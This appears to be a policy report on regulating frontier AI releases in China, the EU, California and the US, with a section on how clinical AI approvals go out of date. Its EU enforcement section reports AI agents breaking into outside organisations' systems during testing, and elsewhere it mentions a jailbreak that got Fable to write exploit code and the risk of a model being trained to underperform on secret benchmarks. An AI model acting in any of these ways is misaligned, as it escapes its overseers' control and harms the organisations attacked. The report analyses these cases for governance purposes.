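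The regulator also acts against products already in use. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that in the first stage of a 2026 campaign the regulator dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. The campaign covered many kinds of violation, so the number does not show how many services lacked a filing.

### What the Chinese tests measure

The safety assessment follows a national standard, GB/T 45654, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but according to its introduction it supports filing and registration, so providers have good reason to follow it. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets out the requirements, starting with the training data. If more than 5% of material sampled from a website or other source is illegal or "unhealthy", the provider may not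 use it.

The provider then builds three banks of test questions and updates them at least once a month:

- At least 2,000 questions test what the model generates. They must cover 31 types of risk, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all of them.
- At least 500 questions are ones the model should refuse. Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance consultancy, gives the pass mark as 95% refusals in a sample of 300.
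- At least 500 are ones it should answer. In another sample of 300, it may refuse no more than 5%.

The last question bank stops a provider from passing by making its model refuse anything sensitive. Its questions must touch on China's political system, beliefs, culture and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any filtering, so a provider cannot reach it by blocking bad answers. Providers still need a filter, and must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week.

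Of the 31 risks, eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or harming the national image. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, seven concern individual rights, and two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. None concerns how good a model is at hacking or whether it would work around its developer's controls, so a new model could be far more capable than the old one and get the same score.

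The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group that translated the standard, questions how far the authorities can enforce its stricter parts when Chinese firms compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

### The algorithm registry, and new versions of a model

China also has an older registry of algorithms, which is easy to confuse with the list of generative services. 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, trace it to March 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose short videos or rank search results. In January 2023, further rules extended it to "deep synthesis", which includes generated text, voices and images. Both the firms that supply the technology and the firms that run the service have to file.

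Under the 2022 rules, a firm must file its algorithm within ten working days of starting the service, but it must file a generative service before launch. A public chatbot may well appear in both registries, and an entry in the algorithm registry does not show that anyone has tested the model against GB/T 45654.

If the details in an algorithm filing change, the firm must amend the filing within ten working days. The rules for generative services are less clear. The standard requires a provider to organise a new in-house safety assessment after "important" updates to its model, but does not define "important" or require the provider to send anyone the results. No published national rule seems to require a new filing for every new version. A provider that replaces its model under the same product name must test it again, but whether the authorities see the results probably depends on the provincial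 office.

### The EU threshold of 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act classifies models themselves, starting with the amount of computing used to train them. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model matches the most advanced ones and poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass this second threshold, which may be before training begins, because companies plan large training runs in advance.

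The developer may argue that its model is less capable than the computing suggests. It cannot rely on safety measures to make this argument, because the Commission's view is that they reduce a risk without showing that the model never posed it. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument.

Computing is a crude measure of capability. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would pass it within months. The Commission can change the threshold, but Bertuzzi reported that it had not committed to doing so, despite requests from experts and governments.

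The threshold can also miss dangerous models that took less computing to train. The Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein design model whose training took about 10^24 operations. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

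### A list of duties

Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with deliberate attacks, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model from theft. The EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

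Article 52 of the Act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, requires the Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. An entry would show the public that a model's developer has the extra duties, not that the model has been approved or permitted. The duties begin when the model meets the legal test, even if the Commission has not yet listed it, and a developer does not need the Commission's approval before release.

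The Commission does not appear to have published the list by early December 2026. Its press release announcing enforcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), links to guidelines, codes and a template but mentions no list. A few days later, researchers at the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin were still working out for themselves which models posed systemic risk. They noted in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that OpenAI had published a training data summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and they could not tell whether the two counted as one model under the law.

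A list might not have settled that question. The Commission treats every version that a developer derives from the same large pre-training run (the long first stage of training) as the same model, even if the developer sells it under a new name. One entry could therefore cover several products with very different capabilities. The Commission chose this rule because nobody has found a good way to separate important changes from trivial ones. It concedes that outsiders may need unpublished technical details to know whether a release is a new model.

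### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions, but the Commission can demand information, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. In serious cases, it can restrict a model in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled.

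The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. It left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them.

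That summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside organisations' systems during testing. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told providers to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the EU's cybersecurity agency was by then testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating both companies over the incidents. The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone or restricted a model so far.

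Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) calls this a structural gap, because the models that escaped were still in testing.

The EU's rules may cover some models that have not been released. If a test model comes from the same pre-training run as one already on sale, the Commission's rule treats them as the same model, and the developer's duties cover that model's whole life. Internal use can also count as placing a model on the market, for example if the company needs the model to provide a service to customers in the EU. But a completely new model that nobody outside the laboratory has used would be hard to bring within the definition.

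### When a modifier becomes the provider

Many companies fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it further on their own data. A company that does this takes on a provider's duties if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission asks whether the extra training used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

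Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on 25 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token, which gives:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^25 operations

The model is above the threshold for systemic risk, and a third of its training compute is 10^25 operations. The table shows three companies that fine-tune it.

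| Company | Tokens | Operations | Share of the original | A new provider under the guideline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A legal publisher | 1 billion | 1.2 × 10^21 | 0.004% | No |
| A software firm | 4 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 16% | No, if it knows or can estimate the original figure |
| A rival AI developer | 9 trillion | 1.08 × 10^25 | 36% | Yes |

If the software firm cannot be expected to know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24, instead of a third of the original figure. The firm has used more than that, so it would become a provider. This gives modifiers a reason to ask the original developer for the figure, and developers who want business customers a reason to disclose it.

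If the original developer did the same extra training on 9 trillion tokens, the Commission would still consider the result the same model, and the developer would not have to send a new notice. The developer's existing duties would cover the change.

The legal publisher would need more than 8 trillion tokens to reach the guideline, far more than all its law reports combined. Yet a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests, which could greatly raise the systemic risk. The guideline is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat a company that did this as a provider, but the company would have no numerical threshold for judging when that might happen. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach the guideline today and expects more to do so as companies use more computing power for them.

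### The updated model report

Most leading developers follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that offers one way to comply with the Act. For each model with systemic risk, a signatory sends the AI Office a report, in substance a safety case, that explains with evidence why the remaining risks are acceptable. The AI Office can question the report, but the developer does not have to wait for approval.

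The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing at run time, new ways of using the model, and a serious incident. For a deliberate change, the developer must finish the new assessment and the updated report before putting the changed model on the market. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools are unchanged or another exception applies.

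On paper this is stricter than UN Regulation 156 on car software, because the triggers concern what the model can do as well as which approved system a change affects. As with car updates, the company decides whether a change is material, although the Commission can now test the model itself.

### California's reports without a list

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has no list or approval step. It took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. California's threshold is ten times the EU's, so the model in the fine-tuning example would fall well below it. Later fine-tuning by the developer counts towards the total.

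A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must follow the framework, review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days. A developer that releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one must publish a report on it, and large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send that office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, which partly covers the stage that the EU definition leaves out.

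*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a way to collect evidence before deciding on stricter rules. The law lets companies design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, and lets public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. But a company can meet much of its duty under SB 53 by publishing an honest account of a poor precaution, and the law does not let California hold back a model, as federal officials did in some case-by-case decisions in 2026.

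### More capability from the same weights

All three systems were designed largely around training, but a model can become more capable without further training. For example, a developer might leave the weights (the parameters set by training) unchanged, but connect the model to a web browser and a command line and let it work on each problem for ten hours instead of ten minutes. The model's success rate on a set of hacking tests might then rise from 15% to 50%. These figures are invented, but developers have measured large gains of this kind.

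In China, the provider could reasonably argue that it had not updated its model and so did not need a new in-house assessment. Even if it repeated the assessment, the scores would hardly change, because the standard assesses the content of answers. The regulator might notice the new product if another company built it on the filed model, since that company would have to register the app. But the new entry in the register would not show that the app could do things the filed service could not.

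In California, computing at run time does not count towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. The developer would have to publish a new report if the model with its tools counted as a "substantially modified" version, but the law is unclear on whether a model with unchanged weights can qualify. If the company first used the stronger system internally, its next summary to the emergency services office should cover any catastrophic risk from that use.

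The change would not trigger the EU's notice rule either, because the training total is the same, and a published list would not change. Under the Code of Practice, the developer would have to update its report if it were a signatory and judged the change to be material. A jump from 15% to 50% would be hard to call immaterial, so the AI Office should have the updated report before customers had the feature. A model below 10^25 operations would have no such report to update. The Commission could designate it, and lists autonomy and tool use among the factors it may consider, but its staff or the scientific panel would first have to find out what the model could now do.

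They would find it harder still if an outside company built the tools. Because that company has done no training, the one-third guideline on computing would never make it a provider, however much its software added to the model's abilities. The Code does expect developers to watch for new uses of their models. A developer that sells access over the internet can see some of these uses in its traffic, but one that has published its weights may not learn of a new tool before the public does.

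## Case-by-case decisions on releasing frontier models in the United States

No US federal law requires developers to get permission before releasing an AI model. But in June 2026, a federal order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models, and officials persuaded OpenAI to limit its new models to about 20 customers. After private negotiations, the public could use Anthropic's main model and OpenAI's new ones within three weeks of each intervention. The rules for China's filings, the EU's safety duties and California's reports are public, but the US government has not published the standard it applied in these cases.

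### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to prepare classified benchmarks that measure how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, determines how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". This test depends on what a model can do, whereas the EU and California start from the computing power used to train it. The test could therefore cover a small but dangerous model, but a developer cannot be sure whether its model is covered without asking the government.

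The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure defend their networks. The order sets no date for public release.

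The order also does not specify what happens if the government finds a serious problem, and it gives developers no rights enforceable in court. Section 3 states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But that clause limits only section 3, and another part of the order preserves agencies' existing statutory powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

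The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), told Congress that the voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria covered too few models, or the review was too short to find the risks.

### Five decisions in four weeks

Officials made five known decisions about individual models between 12 June and 9 July.

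| Date | Decision | Legal basis | Who could then use the model | Reasons made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic needs a licence to give foreign nationals Mythos 5 or Fable 5 | Export control law | Nobody, because Anthropic switched both off | The letter cited the law but gave no details |
| By 25 June | OpenAI should limit its launch of GPT-5.6 | None known; officials made a request | About 20 partners, from 26 June | Security concerns, according to news reports |
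| 26 June | No licence needed for certain users of Mythos 5 | Export control law | More than 100 US institutions | Safeguards were adequate for these users |
| 30 June | No licence needed for either Anthropic model | Export control law | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: selected organisations | Anthropic had made commitments on security |
| By 9 July | OpenAI may release GPT-5.6 widely | None known | The public | None known |

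### The case against Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable, the version for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic employees in the United States, could use either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

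*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Export regulations also let it require a particular company to get a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence service.

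Mayer Brown considers this use of both powers new. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In three published opinions since 2009, it had also advised that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for its concern. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to strike down the directive, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. Because the department soon lifted the controls, the court may never decide the question.

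The evidence is also disputed. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had reported a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Fable then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reports that it gave the same task to at least eight other models, some much weaker, and that all of them could produce the same demonstration.

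If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable only denied attackers what they could get elsewhere. But Anthropic had a strong interest in playing down the report, and the government has not published its evidence. Officials might also have worried that a jailbreak for a minor task would lead to a more serious jailbreak.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 12 June gives a somewhat different account from an administration official. The official said that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. Anthropic could not have met that last condition by improving its safeguards.

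In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. It also pointed out that the government and outside testers had examined Fable's safeguards before launch, so early access had not prevented the dispute. Anthropic still supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided the process was transparent and set out in statute.

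### How the models returned

The letter of 26 June restored access to Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that there were more than 100, including large companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these partners and that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the department had also assessed the risk that the model would be diverted.

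The annex resembles an approved list, except that it names permitted users instead of permitted products. This may explain why the version with fewer safeguards became available again first. Officials could vet a hundred organisations, but not every member of the public who used Fable. The letter did not mention Fable.

Four days later the department ended the licence requirement for both models. According to a letter quoted in Outlook Business's *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks" in the models and to work with the government. Fable became available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic had switched it off.

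Fable returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says this classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also stops harmless coding requests more often. A weaker model answers the blocked requests. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's opinion of the old safeguards makes the original decision harder to understand, though Anthropic is the only public source for that opinion.

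Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, to report significant jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It is unclear whether any of these promises is a legally binding condition. The department could presumably issue another letter if Anthropic broke them.

Mythos remained restricted even though export law no longer required a licence. Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government on which other partners could have access. In mid-July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described a CNBC report that the government now had to approve the partner lists for both Anthropic's and OpenAI's cybersecurity programmes.

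### The restricted preview of GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked it to limit the model to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had pre-emptively asked an American AI company to restrict a launch. The preview began on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer.

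OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes some of the company's evidence. In tests on two web browsers, Sol, the strongest of the three versions, found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request. The government does not appear to have published an assessment of this evidence or said what result would have been good enough.

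OpenAI agreed to the preview as a short-term step but objected to making such a process the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend networks. The public release followed on 9 July, after 13 days. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Without knowing what OpenAI changed, other developers could learn little from the case about preparing their own models.

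### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August and reviewed it with companies three days later, but did not publish it. The executive order makes the benchmarks and threshold classified, but not the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out. An official replied that the government does not have to broadcast a document just because it is unclassified.

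There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer could train its model to do badly on known questions and so escape the designation, and detailed questions might help attackers. These reasons apply much less to procedural rules, such as who may apply, how long a review lasts and whether a company can challenge the result.

Some details of the framework have leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that the framework says it should not be interpreted as restricting open models after release. One of Axios' sources said that the scheme relies on companies wanting good relations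 with the government, which matter little to Chinese developers.

The exemption spares American developers of open-weight models a burden that their Chinese rivals would not face. But it also excludes the releases that are hardest to reverse, because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Anthropic, by contrast, could switch off Fable within hours of the government's letter.

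In September more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports their argument that secrecy favours the largest developers, which have seen the rules. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

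### Later releases and updates

Anthropic kept the same division between its two versions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September that Fable 5.1 was generally available, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic made Fable 5.2 generally available in November, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. Officials may well have tested these models in advance, given Anthropic's promises in June, but no government clearance of any of them appears to be public. No later release appears to have led to a public restriction like those of June.

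It is not publicly known whether an update to a cleared model needs a new review. The letter of 30 June ended the licence requirement for "the Mythos or Fable models", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). This wording might cover later versions or only the two that Anthropic had withdrawn. The letter did not certify any particular version as safe. The executive order has no test for a material change, and if the framework contains one, it is not public.

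Anthropic has promised to give officials early access to new models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to let them test safeguards it builds in response to a significant jailbreak. Anthropic itself would decide which models and jailbreaks meet those descriptions.

Anthropic has said it will keep refining the new classifier so that it blocks less ordinary debugging. If the company relaxed the classifier for this reason, neither promise would clearly apply, because the underlying model would stay the same and nobody would have reported a new jailbreak. Yet a mistake in the update could let through the technique that led the government to act in June. No published rule requires Anthropic to tell officials about the update beforehand, so they might learn of the mistake only from their own tests or another outside report.

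### Is this licensing without a statute?

Critics on both left and right say the government has created a licensing system without asking Congress. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does, because officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public may use it. It warns that a president could secretly favour one political party or a company in which his family had invested. It also cites the administration's earlier dispute with Anthropic, in which the Defense Department sought to designate the company a supply chain risk.

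*What Should Be Done* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group on the right, puts more weight on the lack of a standard for approval. It argued in June that nobody knew what a company had to do to get approval, and that even the administration did not seem to know.

The White House replies that participation is voluntary, since companies still decide when to release their models and section 3 expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. This argument is somewhat persuasive for GPT-5.6, because no known order prevented OpenAI from releasing it to everyone on 26 June.

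But OpenAI made its choice two weeks after another company's refusal had led to export controls. By the official's own account, the administration asked Anthropic to pause and imposed the controls when it could not persuade the company. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, also points out that early access for chosen partners gives companies a commercial reason to take part, and that because the benchmark is secret, they can learn whether a model is covered only by taking part. Reddy thinks developers are unlikely to ignore the scheme after the events of June.

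The charge of licensing without a statute therefore applies differently to the two companies. Anthropic faced a formal licence requirement based on a statute, and the dispute is over whether the statute authorises that requirement. OpenAI faced no known legal requirement but still waited for approval. A company in OpenAI's position may find it harder to challenge the government in court, because there is no order for a judge to strike down. By contrast, Britain's published procedure for self-driving vehicles gives companies a right of appeal.

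### The older debate about licensing

Proposals to license frontier models predate these disputes. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he favoured a new agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. The main argument for licensing is that some harms would be too large or permanent to remedy afterwards. If a model helped someone shut down a power grid, suing its developer would be of limited use, and the developer may not be able to pay for the damage. A licence would let an outside examiner check the evidence before release, and a statute could give every developer the same test and a right to appeal.

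Opponents doubt that an agency could write a sensible test for a technology that changes so quickly, or hire enough people who understand it. They also expect large companies to handle the paperwork better than small ones. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, opposed licensing because he thought the biggest laboratories would capture their regulator. The secret framework has a similar problem, because smaller companies cannot read the rules. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) adds the concern that limits on American releases will help Chinese competitors.

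A licensing law would also raise First Amendment questions, because courts are suspicious of rules that require government permission to publish. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held, in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, that export licensing of encryption source code was an unlawful restraint on speech. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide. The panel's decision is therefore not binding, but its reasoning could help a developer that wants to publish model weights or code.

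Supporters can answer that a model which breaks into computers does more than express ideas, and that a licence based on tested hacking ability would regulate this function, much as aircraft certification regulates flight. This argument is probably stronger for an online service that carries out tasks than for the publication of weights or research. It would be much weaker if officials used licences to control the political opinions in a model's output. The Center for American Progress fears the current system could let them do this in secret.

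In 1965 the Supreme Court held that a state could require licences for films only if the censor acted quickly and went to court to justify any ban. It is uncertain whether courts would apply the same rule to AI models, but a statute with public criteria, deadlines and prompt judicial review would be easier to defend than a secret threshold. A secret threshold may also raise due process problems, because companies cannot know what the law requires of them. A statute would settle whether Congress had given the executive the power to decide on releases, although it would not by itself resolve the First Amendment objection.

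### Bills before Congress

The Remote Access Security Act, one of the 2026 bills that would change this arrangement, would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to export-controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department lacked this power. If Congress passed it, a company in Anthropic's position would lose one of its best legal arguments, but the department would still not have to publish a standard for clearing a model.

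Another proposal, H.R. 6356, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service. A draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would set up transparency and assessment frameworks and security testing for frontier models. Enterprise DNA (2026) reported that the draft would also suspend conflicting state laws for three years in exchange for light federal rules, and that disputes over state powers had stalled the bill in the House.

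The Center for American Progress describes two further bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of the problems that the June decisions exposed. It wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, but only with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. It wants these protections to cover open models too, and to apply whichever legal authority the government uses. Under such a law, the government could still have withdrawn Fable on 12 June, but it would have had to disclose the restriction and defend it in court if Anthropic sued.

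## How quickly an approval goes out of date

An approval is out of date once the system in use behaves differently from the one the authority assessed. The cause may be an update the developer declared to the authority, or an undeclared one, such as a change to Fable's classifier that Anthropic did not mention to officials. Even under a strict rule on updates, performance can change while the software stays the same, because the patients, the equipment or the way people use the system has changed.

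### A declared update

Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, compared two versions of Transpara, a commercial program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. They ran both on the same 117,709 examinations from Norway's screening programme, for which they already knew who had cancer. The newer version was better overall. It gave the top score to 689 of the 737 cancers that screening had detected, compared with 642 for the older version.

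But 11 of the detected cancers lost their top score of 10. The new version did no better on the 200 cancers diagnosed between screenings, where 23 gained the top score and 24 lost it. It also gave the top score to 963 of the 3,071 examinations that had led radiologists to recall a woman who didn't have cancer, up from 774. A manufacturer could truthfully report this update as an improvement, but a hospital that relied on the top score would need to know about all these changes.

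All the images came from one model of scanner at two centres, so the results might differ elsewhere. The comparison appeared in January 2026, 13 months after the newer version became available to clinics.

### Undeclared changes

There do not seem to be good figures on undeclared updates, since researchers can't easily count what developers don't report. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) describes changes to hospital workflows, data and system configuration as "common and often undocumented", but does not measure how common they are. Authorities may learn of a problem only from a third party, as California's did in the Cruise case.

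A product can also change while keeping its name, even if nobody means to conceal the change. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. Anyone who knew only the name could have applied the older checkpoint's results to the newer one. Giving every version its own software identifier would prevent this.

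### Unchanged software with worse results

Kopanitsa followed four clinical AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. All had met their targets before launch. The study excluded systems whose developers retrained them or altered their thresholds, so the software did not change.

The table shows two measures of accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a system assigns a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The calibration slope shows whether predicted risks match actual outcomes. The ideal is 1, and a lower slope means that the system exaggerates the differences in risk between patients.

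| What the system predicted | AUROC before launch | AUROC from the seventh month | Slope before launch | Slope from the seventh month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need for intensive care | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| A diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| A bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

Calibration usually worsened first. In the first six months, the sepsis system's AUROC fell by only 0.01, but its calibration slope fell from 0.99 to 0.86. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would have seen little wrong, but the change in calibration mattered because the system issued alerts when the predicted risk crossed a threshold.

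Changes in patients' demographics explained little of the decline, which was more closely associated with missing and late data, such as laboratory results still pending when the program ran. These are associations in four anonymous systems, so they do not prove the cause. But missing data may be a useful warning sign, because a hospital can see it at once, whereas it may take two weeks to confirm a case of sepsis and two months to confirm some other diagnoses.

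New equipment can make an approval out of date faster. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography program on 115,973 past NHS examinations. The program would have recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic machine, compared with 6.3% on an older one.

The researchers then ran the program at 12 London sites without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set its thresholds using images from 2016, but the trial took place in 2023. The program flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers reset the thresholds, and the program's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Its AUROC was 0.98 on both the old and the new images, so it still ranked the images well, but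 the original thresholds were wrong for the new ones.

Sometimes the cause is another company's update. Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, built several models to tell malignant breast lumps from harmless ones using ultrasound measurements of stiffness. They tested the models on measurements from 385 patients, taken with both the old and new versions of the ultrasound software. With the new version, the AUROC of two models rose, from 0.902 to 0.941 and from 0.872 to 0.934, while that of a third fell from 0.894 to 0.847. The third model itself had not changed, so its developer would have had no update to report.

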